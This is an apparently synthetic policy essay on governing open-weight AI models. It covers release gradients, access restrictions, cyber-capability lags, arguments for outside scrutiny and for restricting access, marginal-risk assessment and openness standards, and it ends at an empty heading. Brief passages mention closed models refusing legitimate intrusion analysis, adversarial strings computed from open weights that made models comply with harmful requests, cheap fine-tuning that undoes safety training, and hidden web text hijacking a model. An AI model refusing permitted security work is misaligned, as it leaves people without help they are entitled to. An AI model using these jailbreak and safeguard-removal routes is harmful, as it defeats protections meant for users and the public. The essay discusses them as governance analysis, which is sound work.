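# Transparency, outside audit and shared oversight as ways to govern open-weight AI models

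## What an open-weight release makes public and what it gives up

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Meta's Llama, the DeepSeek models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM are well-known open-weight families. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers its developer controls, and outsiders can only send it requests.

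Nobody can recall weights once they are public. Some people think transparency, outside audits and shared oversight are the best way to govern open-weight models, while others think the most capable models need limits on who can get the weights. Both positions depend on what a release contains and what the developer can still do afterwards.

### The parts of a release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the parts of an AI system into three overlapping groups: access to the model itself, material that helps outsiders analyse its risks, and material that helps them rebuild it. In practice a release is some selection from these:

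- The weights, usually together with the architecture, which is the plan of how those numbers fit together. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them.
- The training data, meaning the text, code, images or other material the model learned from.
- The training code, meaning the programs that carried out the training, along with settings such as how many examples the model processed at a time.
- Documentation. The usual form is a model card, which describes a model's uses, limits, tests and licence. Some developers add a technical paper, or a datasheet that explains why and how they collected a dataset.
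- A licence, which sets the legal terms of use. Some licences permit almost anything. The Responsible AI License, which the BigScience research community attached to its language model BLOOM, puts conditions on how people may use the model.

An open-weight release normally includes the weights, the architecture, some documentation and a licence, while the training data and training code usually stay private. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes downloadable models, where the developer withholds some parts, from fully open models, where everything is public. Both are commonly called "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, points out that most frontier models (the most capable of their time) with that label are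 only open-weight. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It also describes a fully open release, in which a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

With the weights alone, outsiders can run, test and adapt a model, but they cannot repeat the training or look up whether a particular book, medical record or test question was in the data. Solaiman lists intellectual property, privacy, consent, competition and the fear of misuse among developers' reasons for withholding data and code.

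### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman's paper is also the origin of the usual way to rank releases. It covers generative systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 and places them along a gradient with six levels:

- Fully closed. Nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher began here.
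- Gradual or staged release. The developer widens access step by step, with time for checks in between. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms as it went.
- Hosted access. People use the model through a website or app, as with the image generator Midjourney, and can do little beyond typing requests and reading or viewing results.
- Cloud or API access. Outsiders' own programs send requests through an application programming interface (API), which sometimes lets them adapt the model as well. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 this way.
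- Downloadable. People can obtain the weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
- Fully open. All the parts are public, as with BLOOM or EleutherAI's GPT-J.

Toward the open end, outsiders find it easier to audit and study a system, and the developer finds it harder to control the risks.

Placing releases on a single line from closed to open hides some differences. Staging concerns when people get access. GPT-2 began as a staged release, and now anyone can download it. Gating, which limits access to approved people, can apply to a website, an API or a download. A full description of a release should therefore state who can get which parts, and since when.

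People may be unable to use the parts of a model that a developer releases. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) therefore separate release from access. A part is available once the developer has released it, but accessible only to people who have the means to use it. They divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skills, tools and interfaces) and utility (whether the system serves a person's needs, for instance in their language).

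Hardware is the clearest case. By their estimates, the graphics chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision cost at least $300,000, and those for DeepSeek v3 at least $256,000, not including servers. Few individuals can afford that. But cloud companies rent out the chips, third parties offer both models through their own APIs, and small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer. The barrier also falls with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. So cost seems to delay wide use of powerful open-weight models more than it prevents it.

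### What the developer gives up

When a developer runs its model as a service, users can reach the model only through the developer. This lets the developer detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Publishing the weights permanently ends these options. Some weaker options remain, but several depend on the cooperation of others, especially downstream developers, meaning anyone who adapts a released model or builds a product on it.

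| | Behind a hosted service | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can log requests and look for patterns of abuse. | The developer cannot see copies that people run on their own machines. A company that hosts the model for others may still keep logs. |
| Account bans | The developer can slow down, suspend or block a user. | A ban covers only the developer's own service. |
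| Updates | One fix reaches every user. | A fix works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off. | Download sites can stop offering the files, but existing copies keep working. |

People who have downloaded a model can also remove the safeguards that its developer built in.

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has released. Solaiman describes two episodes that illustrate the difference. Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, so any checks the company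 had planned for the interval had to happen with the model already in circulation.

The contrast between open and closed models is not absolute. Solaiman notes that attackers can do some damage just by sending requests, and Tse and colleagues concede that closed developers have only a limited view of what their customers do with the results. Many users also want the independence they gain when the developer gives up control. AISI counts among the benefits of open weights that no data goes back to the provider, and that the provider cannot change or retire a model that someone depends on.

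### Transparency, auditability and shared oversight

People often use the word "openness" for three different governance tools. Transparency means publishing information about how a developer built, tested and released a model, and about how people use it. Auditability is the degree to which an independent party can check claims about a model against evidence. Multistakeholder oversight means that developers, users, researchers, civil society and governments share in setting or checking the rules.

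Suppose a developer writes in a model card that it removed private medical records from its training data. Publishing that statement is transparency. An outsider cannot confirm it from the weights alone and would need access to the data, or at least a detailed account of the filtering. Oversight concerns whether the filtering was good enough to justify a release and whether anyone besides the developer could have blocked it.

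Transparency, outside audit and shared oversight can each exist without the others. A long model card may contain nothing that an outsider can test. Weights released without a model card still let anyone with the hardware measure how the model behaves. And a company can document a model fully and invite anyone to test it, but still make every decision about it alone.

Besides permission, auditability depends on who conducts the audit and how much access the work requires, according to Solaiman. Solaiman argues for audits both before and after deployment, because some effects appear only in use and are then hard to trace to a particular system. Large datasets are also harder to audit. The Pile, a public text dataset that Solaiman and colleagues consider relatively easy to host, takes up 1,346 gigabytes, and Solaiman found few tools for analysing datasets on the scale that large models use.

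Tse and colleagues count oversight among the benefits of open weights, since regulators, civil society and downstream developers can all evaluate a model they have downloaded. This improves outside checking but gives those groups much less say over the release itself, because they download the model after the developer has decided to release it, and nobody can undo that decision. Developers rarely if ever share how they reach it, according to Solaiman and colleagues.

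### Ways to restrict access

An access restriction is any rule or choice that limits who may obtain or use a model's weights. Besides keeping a model entirely in-house, developers have several forms to choose from:

- Structured access. Selected people use or study the model under conditions, without getting the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the idea to Shevlane, who proposed controlled interfaces through which a developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.
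- Staged release. The developer can stop at any step before the weights are public.
- Gated download. Approved applicants receive the weights. Solaiman considers this unreliable as a technical barrier, because recipients can pass on files or login details, though it still makes sharing harder.
- Eligibility rules. A service or download page excludes people by age or country.
- Licence terms. Alibaba gave the smaller models in its Qwen2 family permissive licences and the larger ones stricter terms. Such terms are hard to enforce against somebody who runs a private copy, and lawsuits cost time and money.

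In most of these arrangements, the developer decides who qualifies for access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* proposes that regulators decide instead, with different tiers of access for learning, exploration and frontier work.

A restriction on one model also works only until someone publishes another with the same capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) from start to finish on its own. The company gave it only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind. Anthropic competes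 with Z.ai and has an interest in the comparison, but independent groups have measured delays of similar length.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the earliest closed model that matched an open-weight model's score on a set of tests. The gap is the time between the two releases.

AISI applied this to cyber attack skills in July 2026, with two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, ranging from technically minded novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI treats the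 network exercise as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

Later measurements fall in the same range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability. The newest result, from 8 December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger security, it matched a closed model from June, though neither model completed the hardest network. In AISI's view, the gap has broadly held while the level of skill available to everyone has risen.

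The delay is shorter for general ability. Epoch AI found an average of four months for January to May 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag for individual releases on a different index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on its release in December. Among earlier flagships, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130, so these figures show no steady narrowing.

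A model can also be further behind in a dangerous skill than its general score suggests. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, but in tests by NIST, the US standards agency, it took control of a target in none of 41 attempts, while the most cyber-capable models succeeded in an average of 20. The cyber results are probably a better guide for decisions about misuse.

All these estimates measure the gap from the day a closed model became available to outsiders. Raschka points out that laboratories may have had equally strong models in private earlier, so the gap between open-weight models and the best existing models is likely larger. The public date matters more for defenders. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which people with access to the strongest closed systems can find and repair weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.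 They have between four and seven months, according to AISI's July figures.

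## The arguments for scrutiny and for restricting access

Both sides accept that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove safeguards. They disagree about how useful outside inspection is and whether it makes up for the lost control.

### The case for scrutiny

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, so more people will.
2. The more people examine a model, the sooner somebody finds its flaws, including those its developer missed.
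3. Outsiders can check little of a closed model, so its developer largely grades its own work, and no single company deserves that much trust.
4. Open weights spread power over AI among many organisations, so one company's failure or bad decision does less damage.
5. Therefore publishing weights makes AI safer on the whole, and governments should be slow to restrict it.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from October 2023, is an early public version of the argument for scrutiny. Its 1,821 signatories include Yann LeCun, then of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. They conceded that people can abuse open models or deploy them badly, but said the same is true of proprietary technology, and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous".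 They differed on how developers should release models, but all wanted more independent research, better tools for regulators to monitor large AI systems, and lower barriers for new companies.

The premises have some support. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point to earlier digital technologies in which outside researchers, often from the groups most exposed to harm, found problems that developers had missed. They add that the developer of a closed model decides alone what it may do, while people who adapt an open model can decide differently. But they also note that access to weights only makes scrutiny possible, and somebody still has to do it. They doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration in the chip market, so the premise about spreading power seems stronger for companies that build on models than for those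 that supply the hardware.

Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, made the same argument in a joint letter in March 2024, while the US Commerce Department was collecting comments on open models. They urged the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of these models.

By July 2026, companies had taken up the argument that individuals had made earlier. Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July, while the US government was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. Most of the letter concerns cost, competition, customers' control over their own data and American leadership. Its safety argument, which is close to Mozilla's, is that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.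 The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) gives an example from the same month, when staff at Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, used open models to analyse an intrusion because commercial closed ones refused the work.

The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks" but want protections to respond to demonstrated harms. They ask policymakers to provide computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions. The letter is more a defence of open weights than of transparency, because the companies do not promise in it to publish their own training data or admit auditors.

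### Who signed, and what they sell

The version of the letter that Nvidia posted on 24 July had 25 signatories, including Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later. The longer list includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

Axios suggests a company's source of revenue helps predict its position. Nvidia, which led the effort with Microsoft according to Fortune (2026), sells chips and gains from every additional model people want to run. Many other signatories rent out computing power, host models or build products on them, and cheap models lower their costs. Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both preparing to go public, sell access to closed models, and free alternatives could cut their margins.

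Revenue does not fully explain who signed, since OpenAI and Google did so even though most of their models are closed. Both companies have, however, published some open-weight models. These interests don't make either side wrong, but the 270 signatures are better evidence that many companies want open weights than that open weights are safe.

### The case for restriction

The fullest case for restricting access to model weights is still *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and other institutions. Seger and her colleagues accept that open release had brought large net benefits for most software and AI up to then. They are concerned about future models that could help people cause serious physical harm or disrupt key functions of society, for example through biological weapons or attacks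 on infrastructure. For some of those models, they expect the risks of publishing weights to exceed the benefits, "at least initially".

They reach this conclusion by asking whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. They borrow five considerations from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe:

- whether attackers and defenders could have obtained the knowledge anyway
- whether they can understand and apply it
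- how many additional people will work on defences
- whether good fixes exist
- how hard it is to get the fixes to everyone who needs them

Publishing ordinary software usually favours defenders. Attackers would find many of the security flaws anyway, a patch normally fixes a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Publishing an AI model helps defenders less, because researchers often cannot tell which part of the model causes a problem, their fixes tend to be partial, and the developer cannot install a fix on other people's copies. Seger and colleagues call this conclusion tentative, since the balance between attackers and defenders will differ between models and uses.

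Publication can also give attackers new knowledge. In 2023 researchers used the weights of two open models to compute strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests when added to them. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so one open release can expose weaknesses in other companies' products. The example can equally support the case for scrutiny, because researchers with access to weights found and reported the problem.

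People who run an open model may also not want to install a safety update. A software patch usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability that some users want, such as producing nude images. Seger and colleagues report that even with ordinary open-source software, developers who build on it fail to install updates more often than not.

In 2023 they judged that existing models were arguably still not capable enough to justify restriction. That judgement now looks out of date for cyber attacks, given the ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to build exploits. The evidence discussed here doesn't settle whether it still holds for biology.

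The report also proposes other ways to get the benefits of openness:

| Benefit | Substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Staged release, approved auditors, and bounties for members of the public who report safety failures | A developer can pick a friendly auditor |
| Safety research | Special research interfaces, or gated downloads for vetted groups | The developer's permissions shape what people can study, and recipients may leak the weights |
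| New applications | Add-ons that the developer or a third party reviews before launch | Somebody else can veto the application |
| Shared control | Public deliberation on major decisions, democratically chosen boards, regulation | Companies have to give up some power |

In 2023 there was little evidence that these substitutes worked. An OpenAI bounty trial for ChatGPT received more than 1,500 submissions, but the company said they revealed little that its own testers had not already found. Seger and colleagues suggest that governments consider making audits compulsory, and that a body with members from several sectors could decide which researchers get access. Without measures like these, restricting access would leave the developer to evaluate its own models, which supporters of scrutiny object to.

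### Finding flaws and repairing them

Much of this disagreement is about whether finding a flaw matters more than delivering the repair. A small example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff.

Suppose a model has one flaw, and each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of *n* reviewers finds it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 92% for an open model with fifty reviewers and 23% for a closed model with five.

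Now suppose that people update only 40% of the copies of the open model, while the closed developer updates its service for everyone. The expected share of copies repaired is 0.92 × 0.40 = 0.37 for the open model and 0.23 for the closed one. On these assumptions, more reviewers can make up for low uptake as long as it stays above 0.23 / 0.92, or about 25%.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, though:

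| Assumption | Open copies repaired | Closed copies repaired |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| All reviewers miss the same half of flaws, and each finds any other flaw with probability 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The closed developer repairs only half of what its reviewers find | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Fifty outsiders test the closed model, each with probability 0.025 because they lack the weights | 0.37 | 0.72 |

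Shared blind spots remove the open model's advantage. Each reviewer still has an average chance of 0.05 of finding the flaw, but the chance that at least one of fifty finds it falls from 0.92 to 0.50, and the uptake needed to break even rises from 25% to 41%. Reviewers could easily share blind spots if they all run the same public tests, so a group with varied skills and interests is much more useful than one whose members repeat one another's work.

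The last two rows show the effect of the closed developer's behavior. If it ignores half the reports it receives, the open model does far better, and outsiders might never learn why. If it invites fifty testers and fixes what they find, the closed model does much better than the open one, even though each tester is only half as effective. Seger and colleagues hope their substitutes will produce this second result, which depends on the developer choosing, or being required, to let the testers in.

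Attackers can also read published weights. Suppose there are twenty attackers, and each finds the flaw with probability 0.05 if they have the weights and 0.01 if they can only send requests. The probability that at least one finds it is then 0.64 for the open model and 0.18 for the closed one. Multiplying these probabilities by the share of copies still unrepaired gives the share that an attacker knows how to exploit. Although more copies of the open model have been repaired, this share is 0.40 for the open model and 0.14 for the closed one.

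If attackers succeed just as often without the weights, the figures become 0.40 and 0.50, and the open model is safer. The two models are equally safe when an attacker without the weights succeeds a little under three-quarters as often as one with them. How much the weights help an attacker therefore matters at least as much as the number of reviewers.

All this applies to flaws that hurt the person running the model, such as a weakness that lets hidden text on a web page take control of it, but not to deliberate misuse. However many reviewers find a problem, almost nobody who wants a model's help with a crime will replace the unrepaired copy with a fixed one.

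### Anthropic's reply

Three days after the industry letter, Anthropic published a response by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He rejects a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Some US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese models. Amodei argues that this would achieve little, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing a model.

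Amodei's main worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not they publish the weights. To counter this, Anthropic supports limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Amodei's secondary worry is misuse and poorly aligned models. He thinks open weights may carry more risk here because developers give up control of them. He proposes mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

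Amodei agrees with the letter's signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. But Amodei disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, Amodei fears that wide access would help attackers more, because a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case.

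The two sides disagree mainly about timing, since neither is asking for a ban. The signatories want protections that respond to demonstrated harms, while Amodei wants evidence before a model is released. If protections come only after a model has been shown to cause harm, that model will still be in circulation. This seems to me a good reason to test models before release, at least where the possible harm is very large.

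But Amodei does not say what counts as sufficiently capable or what should happen after a bad test result. A closed developer could respond with tighter monitoring or customer checks, whereas an open-weight developer might have to retrain the model or withhold the weights. The same test could therefore restrict open models much more than closed ones, which would help companies that sell closed models. Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global, including in China, to be effective, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible.

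### Measuring what a release adds

A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but not whether publishing its weights would add much risk. If attackers already have equally good tools, withholding the weights prevents little harm. The usual approach is therefore to estimate marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible.

Kapoor and colleagues set out a method with six steps. One of the two misuses they work through is automated vulnerability detection, meaning the use of software to find security holes in other software. Their answers date from February 2024:

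1. **Identify the threat.** Name the misuse, the likely attackers and their resources. Here the attackers range from individual hackers to states.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. An attacker needs only one hole, while a defender has to cover all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first and fix what they find. They also use several layers of protection and pay outsiders who report holes.
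4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with an open model. Closed models were not clearly safer, because a request to find a hole looks much the same from an attacker as from a defender.
5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk.** Language models could improve fuzzers and help to explain malicious code. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
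6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same method gave a different answer for sexual images of real people made without consent. The marginal risk was considerable because open image models could produce pictures of specific people, ran on ordinary phones and laptops, and had already caused clear harm. This difference is a good argument for assessing misuses one at a time.

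Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven studies of misuse and found that six left out or only partly completed some of the steps. Those six studies may still be correct, but they were not enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk to society.

I don't think the low rating for vulnerability detection should still guide decisions. Open-weight models are only months behind on cyber tasks, so defenders have a short lead in access to tools. This makes the assumptions in the last step the most doubtful. Someone repeating the exercise today would need to find out whether defenders fix vulnerabilities within that lead, and how much protection vetting users provides before an equivalent open model appears.

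Estimates of added risk also depend heavily on the baseline. A new open model may add little risk compared with last month's open model, but a lot compared with a closed model whose developer screens its users. Kapoor and colleagues allow either comparison, so assessors have to state which one they are making.

A well-known objection to judging each release against what is already available is that small increases in risk can accumulate until somebody publishes an unacceptably dangerous model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the UK government coordinated with experts from about 30 countries, describes this as a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each release raises the risk by 5% over the one before. No single step looks alarming, but fifteen of them more than double the risk. Competition makes this worse because each developer can point to the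 last developer's release as the baseline.

The 2025 report's remedy is to set a tolerable level of risk first and compare marginal risk against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning about accumulation. Tse and colleagues likewise ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the release threshold. They also scale testing to how close a model is to the best closed ones, with light checks for models far behind. A model can still be dangerous after the frontier has moved far ahead of it, so this approach works only alongside fixed limits, which their framework includes as "red lines".

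A fixed limit brings back the original problem, however, because one company's restraint prevents little additional harm if another developer has already crossed the limit. It seems best to report both the total risk and the risk that the new release adds. Even then, as Kapoor and colleagues say, the method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, account for the downsides of not releasing, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

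### Where restricted users go

Restriction could also fail if people get similar models elsewhere. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that limiting open weights without providing a supervised alternative pushes users towards unofficial tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of how people use AI, without a matching fall in risk.

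The concern is greatest for countries with little computing power of their own. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered specialised AI chips. For the rest, a downloadable model that someone else has trained is one of the few ways to run AI without sending data abroad.

The evidence that restriction displaces use is mostly indirect:

- US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This is good evidence that people evade controls on chips, but it concerns hardware and not weights.
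- In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people break workplace rules, which are much weaker than national restrictions.
- Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free software makes it easy to run many of them at home. The growth shows how hard enforcement would be, but it took place without a general restriction on weights, so it cannot show what one would cause.

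None of this compares the same users before and after a limit on weights, or shows how many would move elsewhere and how many would give up, which is what we most need to know. I find displacement plausible for ordinary business use, where substitutes are easy to find, but less so for the most capable models. When those have no available equivalent, a restriction could still give defenders several months. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may offset the gain.

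Gomes adds that closed models share some of these weaknesses. Researchers used OpenAI's own service for customising models to undo the safety training of one of its closed models, with ten examples and for under 20 cents. But Seger and colleagues point out that a company offering such a service can at least inspect the examples customers submit.

Gomes would put checks into the chips that run AI models instead of restricting the weights. One proposal, FlexHEG, combines a tamper-proof enclosure with a processor that verifies how people use the chip. Gomes suggests starting with three rules: the hardware keeps signed records of training runs above a certain size, the most capable models run only on verified hardware that prevents unauthorised copies, and chips report periodically to an oversight body or lose some of their capabilities.

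Much of this does not exist yet. Older chips would stay in use for years without the checks, and a few companies, mainly Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, would have to cooperate. Existing secure computing mostly protects ordinary processors, which in one set of tests ran models about twelve times more slowly than AI chips. Governments could also use the checks for surveillance or to cut off people they dislike. To guard against this, Gomes proposes requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, keeping public logs, and letting rules expire unless they are renewed.

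Gomes criticises the EU's AI Act for relying on training size, since removing safeguards takes very little computing power, but Gomes's own suggested rule of recording only large training runs would not cover those modifications either. Gomes also suggests that the most capable models run only on verified hardware, with no unauthorised copies. This is meant as an alternative to restricting access, but it would itself restrict access, and such models would hardly be open-weight in the usual sense.

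### Release in tiers

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, take a middle position in *Beyond the Binary*, proposing that a model should be as open as its developer can show to be safe. Most models would stay freely downloadable. A frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as UK Biobank handles medical data. Other people could work with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that keeps the weights out of reach. If no form of release is safe, the developer would not release the model.

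Their main evidence is that developers made inconsistent decisions in 2025. Anthropic put extra protections on its closed model Claude Opus 4 because it might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on a general index of ability. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that a general index does not measure weapons risk, so the comparison suggests a gap in standards but doesn't prove that R1 was dangerous.

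Özcan and colleagues warn that publishing training data and code along with the weights can make it easier to retrain a model for harmful purposes. Releases that are easier to audit may therefore be riskier, and they want research into which parts of a release add most to the risk.

Tiered access depends on keeping models from people who haven't been approved to use them. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, but the weights leaked to the public within about a week. Sandboxes avoid this problem but give researchers less freedom. A tier system also needs agreed thresholds, and Özcan and colleagues leave most of that work to government AI safety institutes, whose priorities differ between countries.

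Tse and colleagues have since written a version for open-weight developers, with three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, it uses staged release, vetted access or a hosted service while it evaluates whether to publish. In the red zone, it suspends the release. They also recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because testers have to consider what a skilled team could do with it after removing the safeguards. This recommendation is somewhat more credible because Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, has no obvious commercial reason to hold its own models to a stricter standard. Under the framework, though, the developer would normally decide which zone its model belongs in.

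## What developers disclose and what survives after download

Outside scrutiny depends on outsiders having enough to examine. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, but most say far less about how they produced them. Licence terms and documentation also tend to disappear when other people adapt a model and upload their own versions.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a two-year drafting process. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, without asking permission. To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to provide:

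- the weights, on terms that OSI approves
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data
- "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system"

The last requirement is the most disputed. The developer has to describe all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. But it does not have to hand all of it over. Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides data into four classes:

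| Class of data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy and reshare it | Share it |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Say where to find it |
| Obtainable: a third party supplies it, perhaps for a fee | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable: for example, patient records | Describe it in detail |

This is slightly stricter than the definition itself, which requires only a list of publicly available data and where to obtain it.

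Critics wanted OSI's definition of open source AI to require training data. One contributor to OSI's forum argued for this in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, and added that the definition should be all-or-nothing, as it is for software. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports the critics' view that without fully public data, nobody can fully reproduce a model, and transparency and security suffer.

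OSI replies that privacy law prevents developers from sharing medical data, and that material that is legal to train on in one country may not be legal to pass on in another. If the definition required all the data, only models trained entirely on open data could count as open-source AI, and OSI expects those would be a tiny niche. The volunteers who analysed existing systems for OSI also judged that the training and data-processing code matters more than the data for modifying a model.

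These replies are convincing about modifying a model but less so about checking its training data. A hospital with a good description of the data could assemble similar records of its own and train a similar model. But nobody can search a description to find out whether a particular patient's record was in the original data, and readers have to trust that the description is accurate.

Volunteers tested existing models against the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open source AI. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. OSI does not certify models, and it leaves safety to a separate discussion, so a model could meet the definition and still be dangerous.

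### The Model Openness Framework

The Linux Foundation's *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sorts releases into three classes instead of setting a single bar. Each class includes everything in the one below it:

| Class | What it adds | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, model card, data card | Use, adapt and share the model |
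| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, running and testing the model, test data, supporting software | Check the developer's test results |
| I, Open Science | Research paper, training datasets, data-processing code, weights saved at intermediate stages of training | Reproduce a similar model and examine the whole process |

Two further components, sample outputs and metadata, are optional and bring the total to 17. A data card summarizes a dataset's contents, its purpose and how it was collected.

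Components also need open licences suited to their type, such as a software licence for code or a Creative Commons licence for documents. The framework recommends a data licence for weights, because weights are data and software licences do not clearly cover them. Training datasets are an exception and can have any licence or none. If a developer attaches an acceptable-use policy to the weights, the release does not qualify for any class.

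The Open Source Initiative (OSI) compares its definition to a bar laid across these classes, but the definition matches them only loosely. OSI requires the data-processing code, which belongs to Class I, but not the datasets. A medical model with well-described private data could therefore meet the definition without reaching Class I. A Class II release could fail it if its data card had too little detail.

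### A popular model against both standards

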